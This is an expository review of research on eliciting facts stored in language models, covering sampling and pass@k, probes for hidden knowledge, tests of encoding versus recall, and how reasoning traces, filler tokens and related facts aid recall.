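# Eliciting a Language Model's Knowledge by Searching Over Its Reasoning

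## Stored knowledge, reasoning traces and repeated sampling

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It also stores facts in its parameters, or weights, because this improves its predictions. For example, storing the name of a book's author helps it complete a sentence about who wrote the book. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge. The term excludes facts that a user puts in the prompt or that the model looks up.

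A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning switched off, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings and then correctly named Birendra. Methods for eliciting knowledge try to make this kind of successful recall more common. Many have the model generate many different lines of reasoning, then use search, or a reward for a correct final answer, to favour those that lead to the fact.

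The subject goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which words a model ranked highest for the gap. On facts from the Wikidata database, Google's BERT-large ranked the right word first about 32% of the time and in its top ten about 60% of the time. Other wordings might have worked better, so the paper described these scores as a lower bound on what models know. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, after which the models wrote their own steps before answering. To check whether such prompts merely activate stored knowledge, they moved the steps to after the answer. The gain on school mathematics problems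 vanished, so they concluded that the steps do more than activate knowledge. Their test leaves open whether steps written before an answer can help with recall. Later work explored that possibility. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) divides it into methods that look for a better prompt and methods that have the model generate useful context first, and itself uses training.

### From probabilities to text

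Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should have a high probability as the first token of the answer, and "Darwin" should then be the most probable next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "Charles" had probability 0.8 and "Darwin" after it had probability 0.95 (invented figures), the full name would have probability 0.76.

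Decoding turns a model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same output. That output may not be the most probable text overall, because the most probable token at one step can lead to improbable tokens later. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a second run on the same prompt can produce different text.

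Pure sampling sometimes draws from the vocabulary's long tail of unsuitable, low-probability tokens, which can produce incoherent text, according to *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022). *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that maximizing probability instead makes long texts bland or repetitive. It proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Another common setting, temperature, flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Nucleus sampling can exclude rare facts. If the first token of the correct answer falls outside the retained set after a given piece of text, no number of samples from that point will produce that answer.

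### What a wrong answer shows

The standard test of parametric knowledge is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* and compared it to an exam for which the student must have memorized everything beforehand. Recent benchmarks keep this design. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for example, the model gets no sources, tools or reference answers (the answers the dataset records as correct).

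Some answers scored as wrong are not real errors. Roberts and colleagues scored answers by matching their text against reference answers, then inspected 150 supposed errors by hand. In 20 cases the answer differed from the reference only in phrasing, and in another 20 the dataset had left out acceptable answers. A further 17 questions had no definite answer without extra context, such as a date. The remaining 62% were real errors. Many newer studies instead use a judge model, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. This handles differences in phrasing but not acceptable answers missing from the dataset.

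Even a real error is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that fails to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form it can use in only one direction, so that it can answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig there. Accuracy on that one question cannot distinguish between these cases.

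The wording of a prompt also affects which answer a model ranks first. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the sentence "DirectX is developed by ___", and its top prediction was Intel. With "DirectX is created by ___", it was Microsoft, which is correct. Converted from the reported log probabilities, Microsoft's probability was about 11% under both wordings, while Intel's fell from about 35% to 10%. Someone who saw only the top answers would wrongly conclude that the first wording found no knowledge and the second did. Across 41 kinds of relation, better prompts and combinations of prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%, with no change to the model.

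### The sum over traces

A model that reasons before it answers adds another source of variation. The text it generates before the final answer is its reasoning trace, and a trace together with the answer it leads to is a reasoning path. In the notation of Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, x is the question, c a trace and y an answer. The model first samples a trace and then samples an answer given both the question and the trace. The total probability of an answer is therefore a sum:

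p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) · p(y|x,c)

The left-hand side, p(y|x), is the probability that the model ends up with answer y to question x, whatever it writes on the way. On the right, p(c|x) is the probability that it writes the trace c, and p(y|x,c) is the probability that it then answers y. Σ_c adds up the product of these two terms over every possible trace. There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum directly, so sampling is used to estimate it. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that a single sample shows only one trace, not how much support an answer has from all the others.

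Switching reasoning off corresponds to keeping only the empty trace. Ma and Hewitt forced GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to leave its reasoning blank. It scored 45.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, compared with 60.1% when it had the same weights but reasoned as usual.

To illustrate the sum with invented figures, suppose a model is asked who designed the lighthouse at a small port, and its traces fall into the three kinds shown below. Each chance in the third column is an average over the traces of that kind.

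| Kind of trace (invented) | Probability of the trace | Chance of the correct answer after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the engineer's other lighthouses | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Lists famous engineers of the period | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Confuses the port with another of the same name | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.255 |

One sample is correct 25.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would not reveal this rate, because it follows the same trace on every run. If that trace is a list of famous engineers, the model will probably give the same wrong name each time.

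Search and training are two ways to improve on 25.5%. Search keeps the weights fixed and changes which traces c a procedure visits. If it could recognize the traces that recall the engineer's other lighthouses, and continue only those, it would be right 70% of the time. Training changes the probabilities themselves. It might raise p(c|x) for the useful traces. If the values in the second column were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a single sample would be correct about 48% of the time. Training might instead raise p(y|x,c), the chance of reaching the answer from a given trace. If the lists of famous engineers led to the correct name half the time instead of a fifth, a single sample would be correct 40.5% of the time. In practice, the same weights produce both traces and answers, so training usually changes both terms, and a better score alone doesn't show which one changed.

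### Coverage and selection

Drawing more samples also raises the chance that at least one is correct. In the lighthouse example, each sample misses the correct answer with probability 0.745. Ten independent samples all miss it with probability 0.745 to the tenth power, or about 0.05, so at least one is correct about 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sampled path reaches the correct answer.

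But a user wants one answer, so a person or program has to choose one from the ten samples, a step called selection. Suppose the most famous engineer of the period is a wrong answer with a total probability of 0.40, the correct answer has 0.255, and all other answers share the remaining 0.345. A majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer among the samples, will tend to pick the famous engineer. With ten samples, the famous engineer gets more votes than the correct answer about 65% of the time, fewer about 22% of the time, and the same number otherwise. More samples make the vote worse. With a hundred, the famous engineer is ahead of the correct answer about 96% of the time, even though the correct answer is almost certainly among the samples.

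The same split appears in real measurements, where drawing more samples produced correct answers that selection methods mostly failed to pick out. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on a set of competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement in selection (which they call "precision") from majority voting or a separate scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

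In programming, selection can be nearly automatic, because a system can run each candidate program against tests. Proof checkers can similarly verify formal proofs. Names and dates have no comparable test, and the direct way to check one is to compare it with a reference answer. A method that does this has an oracle, which is a signal of whether an answer is correct that exists only because somebody already knows the reference answer. Coverage always assumes an oracle, so it is an upper limit on what selection could achieve, and a system that must answer new questions may fall well short of it.

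### Measuring coverage with pass@k

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It came into wide use through code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

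One could estimate pass@k by drawing k samples per question and checking whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each question

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over questions. Here c is a count and no longer a trace, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n without replacement, all come from the n − c wrong ones. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is right. With n = 100, c = 5 and k = 10, the ten picks all miss with probability 95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91, or about 0.58, and the estimate is about 0.42.

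Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation, which uses the observed success rate of 5% to compute 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, is biased. It underestimates for k above one, and the error is larger when n is close to k. If someone draws exactly ten samples and one is correct, the set contains a correct answer, so the formula above gives 1, but the simpler calculation gives 0.65. The formula above is unbiased, but its estimate for any one question can still be imprecise. With three correct samples out of 100 instead of five, the result would have been 0.27, and with seven it would have been 0.53. Only the average over many questions is reasonably stable.

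The average over questions also has to be taken last, after pass@k is calculated for each question. An overall success rate of 25.5% with one sample does not imply 95% with ten. If a model always answered about a quarter of the questions correctly and never the rest, its pass@10 would still be about 25%. The growth of pass@k with k therefore reflects how many questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, which the single-sample score does not show. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples help when only one has to be correct.

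Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to closed-book factual questions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question with reasoning on and off, and had a judge model grade them. Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for every model and dataset they tried, and in some cases nearly doubled. But a model that gives every text some probability will eventually produce any answer, so high coverage at a very large k is a weaker result than it looks.

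## Facts that models store but do not state

The potential gain from better search or training depends on how many facts a model stores but does not state. Accuracy on direct questions doesn't measure this, so researchers give the model an easier task, such as ranking candidate answers or completing a passage, and count the facts on which it succeeds there but fails when asked directly. Their estimates are often high, but success on the easier task may not mean that the model knows the fact.

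### Correct answers below the top token

The simplest place to look is among the tokens that the model ranked just below its first choice. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens. For Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, they report 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. Their detailed results at k = 5 are lower, at 48.3% for the most common entities and 36.9% for the rarest. At k = 100, even the rarest reach 87.1%.

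These figures probably overstate what the model stores. Many answers take several tokens, so Tao and colleagues count a token as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the reference answer. "Mar" would count for Martin even if the model was about to write Margaret, and "the" would count for Netherlands. Some matches among a hundred tokens will be accidental, and the paper gives no estimate of how many.

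A second, stricter experiment in the same paper allowed the model to answer "unsure". When it did, the researchers removed that token and other uninformative ones, took the most probable token left, and had the model continue from there. On common DBpedia entities, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% and Llama-3-70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. The method recovered some correct answers, but far fewer than we would expect from the Hits@k scores.

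In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, as did a plausible but wrong one in checks on Llama-3.1. Giving the correct token fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token was already the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it ranked below the top thousand. The correct token's rank therefore helps predict whether the model can finish the answer.

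The cue also reveals part of the answer, so Sok and colleagues caution that a correction alone does not show that the model stores the fact. As a control, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same answer type and prior probability, and the models continued the correct ones more confidently. But when they searched over possible first characters without using the reference answer, accuracy rose little because the models favored their own wrong starts.

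### Ranking whole answers

A single token is a poor stand-in for an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge as the ability to rank complete answers. For a question q, they take a set of correct answers, including different wordings, and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S gives each answer a number. They then form every possible pair of one correct answer a and one wrong answer ã, and compute

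K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If K equals 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which the paper treats as full knowledge. The complete definition also averages over rewordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation.

The value of K depends on how answers are scored. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the "correct" option when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its next-token probabilities.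 For their internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge when K is higher under the internal score than under every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

The example question, put to Gemma-2-9B, is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three of the four scores.

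| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The classifier ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But K measures only the order of the answers, and the classifier gives both correct answers a probability below one half, so anyone using it to accept or reject single answers would have rejected both.

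### Answers that never appear in a thousand samples

The full study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and usually unique. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more, and a judge model labelled them. The researchers added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it.

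K was higher under the classifier than under any external score for all three models and all four question types. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular model. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one.

For 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Counting only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the reference answer had a generation probability below 1% lowers this to 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. For most of the other questions with no correct sample, the classifier did not rank the reference answer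 first, so the study offers no evidence that the model had full knowledge of those facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier for selection:

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest classifier score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
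| Oracle choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers by classifier score gave a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have added another 40%, also relative to greedy decoding. A real system cannot achieve that gain, because the models never sampled those answers. The oracle row shows coverage at 1,000 samples, and the gap between it and the classifier's 23.7% shows that the classifier also often failed to select a correct answer when one was available. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses.

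The prompt required the models to return only the answer, so the 1,000 samples were short answers without reasoning traces. The result therefore does not show whether reasoning would have produced the missing answers.

### What the classifier may have learned

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up something that the model does not use. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data and, for questions about spouses, made sure that no one in one set appeared in the other with the roles reversed. They took the wrong training answers from the model's own samples, because a classifier trained on invented ones might learn only that improbable answers are wrong. They also checked 1,080 of the judge model's labels by hand and estimated that the judge was over 99% accurate.

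A classifier trained on correct answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones can do well by recognizing easy questions. To prevent this, the researchers trained it mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. K avoids this problem at test time because it only compares answers to the same question.

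Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show why this precaution matters in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On full test sets, classifiers that used a different model's hidden states generally did about as well as those that used the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's hidden states could indicate which questions were hard for the other. On the questions where two models differed, using the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Much of what such a classifier detects is therefore the general difficulty of a question. This result does not overturn the findings of *Inside-Out*, whose classifier also takes the candidate answer as input.

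The classifier may still have learned a shortcut from its training data, favouring answers that have the dataset's wording. The correct examples matched that wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. The reference answers added at test time also have the dataset's wording, so the classifier could rank them highly for their style rather than their correctness. Adding wrong names in the same style to the list of candidates would test this.

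Even a classifier that did not rely on shortcuts would show only that the hidden states contain information about which answer is correct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which trains similar classifiers on true and false statements, acknowledges that it is unclear whether models use this information when they make predictions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that classifiers trained on one task fail on very different tasks, and *Inside-Out* trained and tested on the same four types of question. For elicitation, P(True) is stronger evidence in one respect, because it comes from the model's own output, so the information it reflects can already influence what the model writes.

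### Testing a fact in its original context

Calderon and colleagues do not use hidden states, so they can test commercial models whose weights are not public. They test whether a model can reproduce a fact in the kind of text it probably learned the fact from, and whether it can answer questions about the same fact without that text. They call the first ability encoding and the second knowing.

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first encoding test, the model receives the opening of the band's article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. The second test replaces the unfinished last sentence with a question. Another four tasks are questions without the text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist in different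 wordings, and two reverse questions ask for the band. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

A model gives eight responses to each task and passes the task if more than half of the gradable responses are correct. It encodes a fact if it passes either encoding test, and knows the fact if it passes all four open questions. The researchers ran these questions with and without "thinking", their term for generating a reasoning trace. The combinations give five knowledge profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of the 13 models.

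| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

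GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but they fail to recall 26 to 34% without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures, where the model does not store the fact, fall from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures, where the model stores the fact but does not produce it, rise from 13% to 32%.

Recall fails most often for rare facts and reverse questions. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second. GPT-5 directly recalls 82.9% of encoded facts for direct questions and 74% for reverse questions.

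### How much the encoding test proves

Completing a passage may require less than knowing a fact. A model might have memorized the sentence about Love and Money as a string of words and be unable to use it for anything else. The passage, typically about 100 words long, might also contain clues that let the model guess the answer.

Calderon and colleagues tried to limit guessing when they built the benchmark. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to select facts and told it to reject answers that the preceding text made too easy, such as South Africa for an airline based in Johannesburg. They also switched thinking off in the encoding tests so that models could not work out the answer in writing. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the required share of correct responses from half to 99%. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of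 a sample of responses.

The two definitions also differ in strictness. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model passed each of the six tests 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would encode 96% of facts and know only 41%, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the gap between encoding and knowing.

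GPT-5 directly knows about 65% of the facts it encodes if it has to pass all four questions, but 82.9%, the figure given above, if only the two direct questions count. By this rough correction from the published figures, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall falls by half, from about 35% to 17%. Much of the measured gap therefore comes from requiring the fact in both directions. Wording contributed little, as the researchers found no significant difference across 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural versions, unlike the earlier results with BERT.

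Calderon and colleagues argue that failing a reverse question does not mean the model never stored the link in that direction, because reverse questions in multiple-choice form were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models. Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, however, since a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after extra training on a specialist subject, which cut exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 65.03% to 43.95% while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Those benchmarks test different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison cannot show that the model still recognizes the answers it stopped giving.

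The best support for the encoding test is that it predicts which facts a model will recover by reasoning. In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. For facts that were not encoded, Calderon and colleagues give a range of 5 to 15%, although the running text of their paper has 5 to 20%, and the published shares for GPT-5-mini work out to about 19%. Such a large difference would be surprising if the encoding test measured only the ability to recite. They conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it already stores. Part of the difference may arise simply because widely repeated facts are easier both to complete in their original passages and to reach by reasoning.

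## Why generating text helps a model recall a fact

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many stored facts, which is puzzling because their questions required no deduction. Single-hop questions like theirs ask for only one fact, such as where Oasis played its first gig. When a question combines several facts, such as where a book's author was born, it helps to write down the author's name first. A single-hop question has no such intermediate step.

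In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues studied this puzzle in three hybrid models, in which users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions of which about 90% are single-hop, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and covers the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Reasoning raised pass@k throughout, and the gap often widened as k rose to 100. If reasoning traces only increased the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, repeated sampling without reasoning would have caught up.

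Thinking could also raise pass@k by making a model's answers more varied, without improving its access to the fact. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting how many of a model's eight responses to a question were correct. More variety might produce one or two correct responses where there had been none, but it could not make nearly all of them correct. In most of the models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised both the share of questions with at least one correct response and the share with nearly all correct. In Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, thinking raised the share with at least one correct response but lowered the share with nearly all correct. Generating text before an answer can therefore merely make a model's guesses more varied. The benefit to recall may depend on training, although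 these model families also differ in other ways.

### Measuring the gain across all values of k

Gekhman and colleagues summarize the effect of reasoning in one number, Ω (omega):

Ω(N) = [Σ_k k · (ON_k − OFF_k) / OFF_k] / Σ_k k

ON_k and OFF_k are pass@k with reasoning on and off, and both sums run from k = 1 to N. Ω is the average of the relative gains at each k, weighted by k. Suppose N is 2, pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and pass@2 rises from 0.30 to 0.45 (invented figures). The relative gains are 25% and 50%, so Ω is (1 × 25% + 2 × 50%) / 3, or about 42%. The study used N = 100, where values of k above 50 carry about three-quarters of the weight, so Ω mostly describes what a model can reach in many attempts.

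Ω was higher for weaker models. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that these models have more knowledge they cannot reach directly. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a gain of ten percentage points is a 50% improvement on a score of 20% but only 20% on a score of 50%.

The researchers also used Ω to test whether reasoning helps by breaking questions into steps. They called a SimpleQA-Verified question complex if the dataset labeled it as requiring reasoning or several steps, and simple otherwise. The gain from reasoning was no larger on complex questions than on simple ones, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the 95% confidence interval for complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions, so the intervals were wide and the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, breaking questions into steps does not explain the large gain on simple questions.

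### Extra computation

A longer trace may help regardless of its content. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and at later tokens it can use what it computed at earlier ones. Text between the question and the answer therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers, even if the text is meaningless. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer.

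To test this, they replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Single-sample accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real traces gave 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of questions. By this rough comparison, filler produced about three-quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. Filler did less well over many samples, and no length of it matched the real traces on Ω.

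Reasoning mode alone cannot explain the gain. To test whether the mode helped by itself, for example because the model had seen more training examples in it, the researchers kept reasoning on but inserted "Let me think." only once. This short filler consistently did worse than the full-length version.

One example of the effect is a question about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. In its real reasoning trace, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run, but it then gave the correct year, 2018. The model also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single phrase.

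Adding filler helps only up to a point. On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω rose with filler length, with small fluctuations, up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer real reasoning traces reduced false answers in some models, including Grok-3 mini, and increased them in others.

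The filler experiment does not show that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) placed strings of meaningless characters before math questions. Accuracy rose in all six models they tested, for example from 72.3% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the models could not have used the characters' positions to work on a question that came after them. They attribute the gain to a general shift in the values inside the model's first layer. Long filler might have a similar side effect in Gemini, and the single-phrase control does not rule this out.

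Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) give better evidence that models compute over filler in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what Mozart's age at death plus 93 equals. Filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%, while filler before the question gave no gain. They then paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's stored internal values at the filler positions from one question to the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking for the second question, and the model output it 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore held information specific to the question, and the model used it.

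But this extra computation may have helped with the addition more than the recall. When the model answered wrongly on a related task that required adding two facts, both facts were still readable in its internal values, and only the sum was missing. The Gemini experiment is still the main evidence that filler alone improves recall.

### Related facts

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that when a reasoning trace improves a model's performance, the improvement alone does not show whether the visible text, the added computation or the model's hidden states caused it. The paper gives most weight to experiments that hold the amount of computation fixed. Gekhman and colleagues ran such an experiment to test whether the content of a trace also matters.

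The real traces tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a planned search, and they rarely contained a derivation. The researchers hypothesized that stating related facts makes the correct answer easier to retrieve. They call this effect factual priming, after priming in psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

Gemini-2.5-Pro first extracted every self-contained factual statement from the trace. Gemini-2.5-Flash then removed statements that only repeated the question. Finally, Gemini-2.5-Pro removed statements that revealed the answer, checking once for the reference answer and once for the answer the model had given, since the two could differ. It kept statements that mentioned either answer in another context.

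The researchers either switched reasoning off and put the listed facts in the prompt, or left reasoning on and replaced the trace with the facts. Each condition had a control that used meaningless sentences of about the same length, so extra computation could not explain a difference between the facts and the filler. Performance was considerably better with the facts in both conditions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the facts matched full reasoning while using far fewer tokens.

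For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal only with reasoning on. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the nine earlier kings on the list. With reasoning off and the remaining facts in the prompt, the model still answered Birendra. When filler of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king.

The filter could still leave strong hints because it kept statements that mentioned the correct answer without linking it to the question. A stricter version removed every statement that mentioned the answer. The gain shrank but remained well above the filler control, so copying a name from the list cannot explain all of it. But the filler contained no facts, so these comparisons do not show whether the facts must be true or relevant. Lists of unrelated facts, or of false facts on the same subject, would test that.

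Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained one model to recall facts as short statements and gave these to a separate, unchanged model, which answered the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three multi-hop datasets rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. On three single-hop datasets, the gains were only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Because the answering model's weights stayed fixed, the improvement had to come from the added statements. The statements may not have worked by priming, though, because the training reward did not discourage the first model from including the answer in them. The prompts also included facts retrieved from documents, so this was not closed-book question answering.

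### False facts in the trace

If related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check each fact separately in 100 traces per question. They discarded traces that had no facts or had facts the checker could not confirm or refute. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and hallucinated if at least one was false.

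On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These totals combine easy and hard questions, and a hard question may produce both false facts and wrong answers without one causing the other.

To reduce this problem, the researchers compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's success rate with clean traces against its rate with hallucinated ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be about 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

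If those lines pass through zero, a question with a 50% success rate after clean traces would have a rate of about 42% or 43% after hallucinated ones. This relative drop is much smaller than in the combined figures, so question difficulty probably accounts for much of the original gap. Even the smaller drop is uncertain, because some success rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean rates pushes a fitted slope below 1 even when there is no real difference. Averaging the within-question differences would avoid this bias.

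The audit may also have mislabelled some true but obscure facts as false, because the checker was told to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. The researchers checked 20 labels by hand and found all of them accurate, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of 10%.

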